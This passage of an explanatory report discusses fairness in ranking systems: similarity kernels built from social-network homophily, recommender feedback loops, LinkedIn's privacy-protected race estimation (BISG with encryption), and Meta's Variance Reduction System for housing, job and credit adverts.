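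On the credit data, the researchers measured the gap in exposure relative to relevance between applicants under 25 and older ones. At the same ranking quality, SenSTIR typically left a smaller gap than Fair-PG-Rank, which uses age labels to penalise this gap directly. On a second dataset, of web pages divided into high and low quality, SenSTIR's ranking quality fell gradually as the gap shrank. Fair-PG-Rank's ranking quality and gap both got worse as its penalty increased, so the baseline that SenSTIR beat did not always reduce the gap it penalises.

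The gap measure also counts a gap only if the group with higher average relevance gets more exposure per unit of relevance than the other group. Giving both groups equal exposure would score zero, the best possible score, so a method can do well by making its rankings more random. Comparing methods at the same ranking quality, as the researchers did, largely guards against this.

The smaller gap fits the earthmover result described earlier, because SenSTIR's distance brings younger and older applicants closer by removing differences related to age. A distance based on friendships would not do this in a network with strong homophily.

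A baseline that removed the age-related information before training an ordinary ranker reduced the exposure gap only slightly. When the researchers switched every applicant's gender, its rankings also changed more than those of a ranker trained with that information, perhaps because it relied more on gender once age was gone. At its strongest settings, SenSTIR produced the same rankings after the switch, although the researchers had used only age to define similarity.

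## What real networks and deployed systems show

The network kernel worked for country on Last.fm, where assortativity was 0.90, but failed for gender on Deezer, where it was 0.02. Most networks will fall between the two, and how well the kernel works will depend on the attribute, the group sizes and how the links formed. LinkedIn and Meta have both published how they handle missing race labels, and both estimate race from surnames and locations instead of social links.

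### Which attributes shape people's ties

By 2001, sociologists had found that personal networks divide most strongly by race and ethnicity, followed in roughly this order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. A similarity kernel built from friendships is therefore more likely to reflect ethnicity than gender, which fits the failure on Deezer.

This order is only a rough guide, because homophily also depends on the kind of tie. Adolescents tend to name close friends of their own gender, ethnicity, religion and social class, but the tendency is weaker for looser ties. A platform that counts every follow as a link will record many loose ties. On Instagram, women strongly prefer to comment on other women's posts, while men show little gender preference, so a kernel built from comments might group women together better than it groups men.

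Some networks have little homophily. *Engineering Social Networks* (2026) studied students who were initially assigned to social groups and classrooms. It found relatively limited homophily by academic ability, parental wealth, parental education or sex, and little sign that sharing a group or classroom changed this. A kernel built from such a network would probably reflect shared classrooms more than parental wealth.

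### Small groups are harder to find

*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) reports clear racial homophily among White, East Asian and Indian authors of computer science papers. For Black, Latinx and Southeast Asian authors, the rate of same-race collaboration did not differ significantly from chance. Middle Eastern and North African authors, the largest of the minority groups, were an exception. A statistical test can detect a preference in a small group only if the preference is strong, so these results don't prove that the other three groups had none. A similarity kernel would have much the same difficulty picking up weak preferences in small groups.

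Group size also affects measures of homophily. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, list 16 measures for ordinary networks and warn that the simplest, the share of links within groups, depends heavily on group size. If 10% of people are women and links ignore gender, 82% of links join people of the same gender. If 20% are women, 68% do.

This complicates the findings of *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time* (Cao, Helic and colleagues, 2024), which tracked gender in emails at Enron, on the boards of 384 Norwegian companies and among computer science authors. In all three networks, the share of same-gender links fell over time, by at most 16% in relative terms. The share of women also rose, so some of the fall would have happened even if gender had never influenced a link.

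Assortativity corrects for chance, but Saxena and colleagues say that unequal group sizes still bias it severely. Suppose two people from the same group are four times as likely to be linked as two people from different groups. Assortativity is 0.6 if the two groups are equal in size, but only 0.28 if one group makes up 10% of the population, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

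However, the lower number is useful for designing a kernel. In the second network, only 31% of a minority member's contacts belong to the minority. Suppose majority members get three hours of advice each and minority members get one. Replacing each person's hours with the average of their contacts' hours shrinks the two-hour gap to 0.56 hours, or 0.28 times its original size. With equal groups, it would shrink to 1.2 hours. For two groups, this kind of averaging multiplies the gap by exactly the assortativity. These calculations are new and apply only to direct contacts. Laplacian eigenmaps use the wider pattern of links and can do better, provided the division between the groups stands out from the network's other patterns.

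### Links that nobody recorded

Records of a network also omit links. If the omissions are random, the share of links within groups stays about the same, but the kernel becomes noisier because it is based on fewer links. The distortion is worse when people conduct their closest relationships off the platform. In the network with two equal groups, 80% of links are within a group. If the platform records all the links between groups but only half of those within them, the recorded within-group share falls to 67% and assortativity falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

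The definition of a link matters too. In the Norwegian data, two directors are linked if they serve at the same company, so a kernel would tend to group directors by company. In the Enron data, a link is an email exchange, which may reflect reporting lines as much as friendship. Both are examples of the confounding discussed earlier. Cao and colleagues inferred gender from names in the Enron and computer scientist data, and errors in those labels would usually make homophily look weaker than it is.

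### Recommenders that change the network

Many online links form after a recommendation. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes choice homophily, which comes from people's own characteristics and preferences, from induced homophily, which comes from the network's structure and from algorithms that determine who sees whom. A single snapshot of the links mixes the two.

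They separate them with a Hawkes process, a model in which each interaction temporarily raises the rate of further interactions. In the simplified version they fit to data, the long-run rate of interactions for a pair of groups is

μ / (1 − α/β)

where μ is the baseline rate, α is how much each interaction raises the rate and β is how fast that effect fades. The ratio α/β is the average number of further interactions that each one directly triggers, and it must be below 1 for the rate to settle.

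Suppose the baseline is three interactions a day within groups and two between them, so 60% are within groups. If each interaction triggers an average of half another of the same kind, the rates double to six and four, and the share within groups stays at 60%. If interactions between groups trigger only a quarter of another on average, their rate is 2.67, and induced homophily raises the share within groups by nine points to 69%.

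Perez and colleagues then simulated a network with three sensitive groups and let different recommenders suggest links. The table shows the estimated share of interactions within groups, averaged over ten runs, for recommenders that kept their original training and for those retrained midway on the network they had helped create.

| Recommender | Designed for fairness | Trained once | Retrained |
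|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 75% | 80% |
| Node2Vec | No | 63% | 65% |
| CrossWalk | Yes | 73% | 81% |
| UGE | Yes | 68% | 71% |
| DeBayes | Yes | 64% | 63% |
| FairDrop | Yes | 63% | 61% |

Retraining clearly increased homophily for both GCN, a standard graph neural network, and CrossWalk, a method designed to be fair. Node2Vec, which has no fairness component, did about as well as the best fair methods. Differences of one or two points are within the variation between runs.

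This feedback can help or harm a kernel. A recommender that strengthens ties within ethnic groups makes those groups easier to find, while one that strengthens ties based on musical taste makes the kernel reflect taste. A kernel penalty could also weaken the kernel it depends on, because if it led a platform to suggest more contacts across groups and people accepted them, the next kernel would separate the groups less well.

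A designer could build the kernel only from links that formed before recommendations began, or record which links followed a recommendation and leave those out. The first kernel would go out of date, and the second would still include links that recommendations caused indirectly, such as those between people who met through a recommended contact.

The Hawkes model is less useful here because measuring homophily by ethnicity requires knowing which interactions cross ethnic lines. Perez and colleagues also estimate the baseline as the plain rate of interactions before recommendations start, so they count any reinforcement that happened without an algorithm as choice. Few platforms have records from before they introduced recommendations.

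Feedback and outside events can also change a network quickly. Perez and colleagues inferred users' political orientation from hashtags in a sample of political interactions on Twitter/X from 2021. The estimated share of interactions within political groups peaked in July, before Germany's federal election, though they do not claim that the campaign caused this. A kernel built in July might still separate political camps more sharply than one built in a quieter month.

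Cao and colleagues simulated alternative histories of their networks and found that extreme homophily could make recommendations favour one gender even when both were equally common. A kernel finds groups most easily in networks with strong homophily, so these may include some of the networks with the largest gaps between groups.

### How LinkedIn estimates race and ethnicity

LinkedIn wants to check whether its ranking systems serve racial and ethnic groups equally well, but only about 6% of its US members have answered its voluntary survey on race and ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes PPRE, the system LinkedIn uses to make up for the missing answers.

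The main ingredient is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two tables from the 2010 US census. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area. For each of six groups, the method multiplies the two figures:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The method then rescales the six results to add up to one. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live in a certain postcode area. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 4 gives 0.6 and 1.6, so someone with that surname in that area has a 27% chance of being White and a 73% chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which Osoba and colleagues acknowledge is probably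 false.

Two teams then compute the results together. The responsible AI team holds the race data, and the product team holds the data on how well a ranking system served each member.

1. The responsible AI team adds noise to the survey answers. It keeps 94.7% of them and replaces the rest with one of the other five categories at random.
2. It combines these answers with the surname estimates. If a probability is above 0.825, it lowers it by a small random amount and spreads the difference over the other groups. Otherwise, near-certain values could reveal who had answered the survey.
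3. It encrypts the member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
4. The product team also sends its own encrypted IDs and results, and the responsible AI team encrypts those IDs a second time. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so each member has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The responsible AI team matches the rows and discards the IDs.
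5. It decrypts the race probabilities but not the results. The results have a kind of encryption that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the team can still compute weighted totals for each racial group.
6. The product team decrypts the totals, which a random factor disguises, and divides them to get an average for each group. The random factor cancels out.

The average for group j is

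Σᵢ pᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that member i belongs to group j, and vᵢ is the member's result. This has the same form as a neighbourhood average. Each member's probabilities add up to one, just like a column of a kernel, so LinkedIn's estimates amount to a kernel with six named neighbourhoods instead of one per person. Osoba and colleagues do not draw this comparison, but it follows from the formulas.

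Uncertain estimates therefore make gaps look smaller, just as uniform similarity does. With two equal groups, if every member had a 70% probability of belonging to their true group, the measured gap would be only 40% of the real one. The advantage of named neighbourhoods is that LinkedIn can compare the probabilities with survey answers. Its comparison showed that adding first names barely improved the estimates, and that dropping location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

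The survey is an imperfect check because its respondents are not typical. In an earlier analysis, 34.6% of White respondents held senior roles, compared with PPRE's estimate of 23.3% for White members in general.

### What LinkedIn guarantees and what it found

Osoba and colleagues list six guarantees. Neither team ever holds a member's identity, race probabilities and results together in readable form. The measurement runs only on rows without identities, and the teams exchange only encrypted data. Shuffling stops the responsible AI team from working out by position whose records the product team holds. The noise, the adjusted probabilities and LinkedIn's internal rules make it harder to identify people by comparing repeated measurements. The system discards the doubly encrypted IDs before the calculation begins.

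Only the noise in the survey answers satisfies a formal standard, local differential privacy, which limits how much a recorded answer can reveal about the true one. At LinkedIn's setting, ε = 4.5, any recorded answer can be at most e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely for one true answer as for another. That is a loose limit. If 10% of respondents are Black, someone who saw a recorded answer of "Black" could be 91% sure that it was true. Osoba and colleagues agree that 4.5 is high for a standalone guarantee and rely on the other protections as well. The formal guarantee also does not protect the 94% of members who did not answer the survey.

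Some of the protection depends on both teams following the rules. The probabilities for a rare surname in a particular area may be nearly unique, so a team that kept members' names and recalculated the estimates might recognise some rows. It would learn that those members were in the product team's data, but not their results, which remain encrypted.

Osoba and colleagues report two measurements on live systems. In the first, they tested whether a system that ranks members put less relevant people above more relevant ones because of their group, and found no significant evidence of this in the top six positions. To get enough data, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, so a disadvantage for one of these populations could be offset by an advantage for another.

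The second compared how well a recommender ranked items for members of six racial groups and found no significant differences. All six averages were more than 20% below the average for the full test data. Differences between the groups can't explain this shortfall, because the six averages, properly weighted, must equal the average for everyone measured. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the measurement left out people outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

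LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. For two independent and equally precise averages, this requires a gap about 40% larger than a direct test of the difference would. Uncertain race estimates also shrink the measured gap, so the system may report "low bias" when the true gap is moderate. The researchers checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data, and it matched the correct answers to within 0.0003, but this does not confirm that the race estimates are accurate.

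### How Meta adjusts who sees an advert

LinkedIn uses its estimates only to measure gaps, while Meta built a system to reduce them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled and developed the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it later extended to adverts for jobs and credit.

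*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how VRS works. For each advert, VRS compares each group's share of the advert's impressions (the times it was shown) with the group's share of all advert impressions among the eligible audience. If women receive 60% of the advert's impressions but 50% of all impressions among that audience, the "variance" is 10%. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG. Under the settlement, the racial variance had to be at most 10% for 81% of housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times.

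When an advert's audience differs from the target, VRS raises or lowers the bids that Meta places for individual users. The part that chooses the adjustment receives an embedding, which is a list of numbers summarising the user, and a noisy measurement of the current variance, but not the user's race or gender. Meta thus uses estimated labels to measure the variance and something closer to similarity to adjust the bids.

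Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, one with VRS and one without. In all 18 tests of race, racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5%. They had to estimate the target from the VRS adverts' own audiences, so those adverts may look somewhat closer to the target than they were. In a smaller test, labelling an advert as housing kept racial variance below 10%, but labelling it as employment or credit did not.

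The fairer adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost advertisers 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair product advert, both groups compared saw it less. A system could lower the penalty in the Last.fm experiment in the same way. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative to VRS that splits an advert's budget, and it reached more people in every group at lower cost.

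The settlement also counts how often an advert appears, not how many people see it. Showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal treatment. A kernel penalty on total exposure would have the same problem unless the designer limited how much repeated views count.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) reports that VRS still applied to housing, employment and credit adverts in mid-2025. By then, Meta had replaced its credit category with a broader one for financial products and services (Meta, *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. In September 2026, the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that Meta still had special rules for these kinds of adverts, but it is unclear whether VRS was still running.

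### Comparing the privacy claims

A network kernel never assigns anyone to a racial group, and strictly speaking, LinkedIn doesn't either, because it only computes probabilities. The bigger difference between the two approaches is in what they store and what others can check.

A kernel needs data about who knows whom, which can be as sensitive as the labels. A person's friendships can reveal their religion or sexual orientation even if they never disclosed it. A ranking system that applies the penalty every day has to store the kernel or the network positions used to compute it, whereas LinkedIn deletes its member-level race estimates after each measurement. The kernel method has no formal privacy guarantee. LinkedIn's method has one, but it is loose and covers only survey answers.

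Encryption could also protect a kernel, because neighbourhood averages are weighted sums, which LinkedIn's kind of encryption can compute. But decrypting one average per person would reveal far more than decrypting six group averages. For a kernel built from 17 coordinates, the teams could instead decrypt only the 18 totals per item mentioned earlier. This is a suggestion, not an existing system, and the totals would still need protection against anyone comparing them before and after one person joined.

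Estimated labels are easier to audit, because an outsider can check how often they match people's own answers. But they are less accurate for some people than for others. A Black member with a surname common among White people, living in a mostly White area, counts mostly as White. If such members also get better results than other Black members, the measured gap will be wrong, and more data cannot fix it. The method also depends on census tables and racial categories that the United States has and many other countries lack. A kernel can be built anywhere with a network, but an auditor needs some labels to tell which groups its neighbourhoods represent.

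Airbnb, which Osoba and colleagues cite as another precedent, also estimates demographics, using an outside organisation to measure gaps in how often hosts accept bookings. According to these descriptions, none of the three companies' systems uses a kernel penalty. No deployed example is known, although a company could use one without publishing it. Estimated labels may be more attractive partly because of requirements like those in Meta's settlement, which set targets by race and gender. A company could not prove that it had met such targets by reporting inequality between unnamed neighbourhoods.
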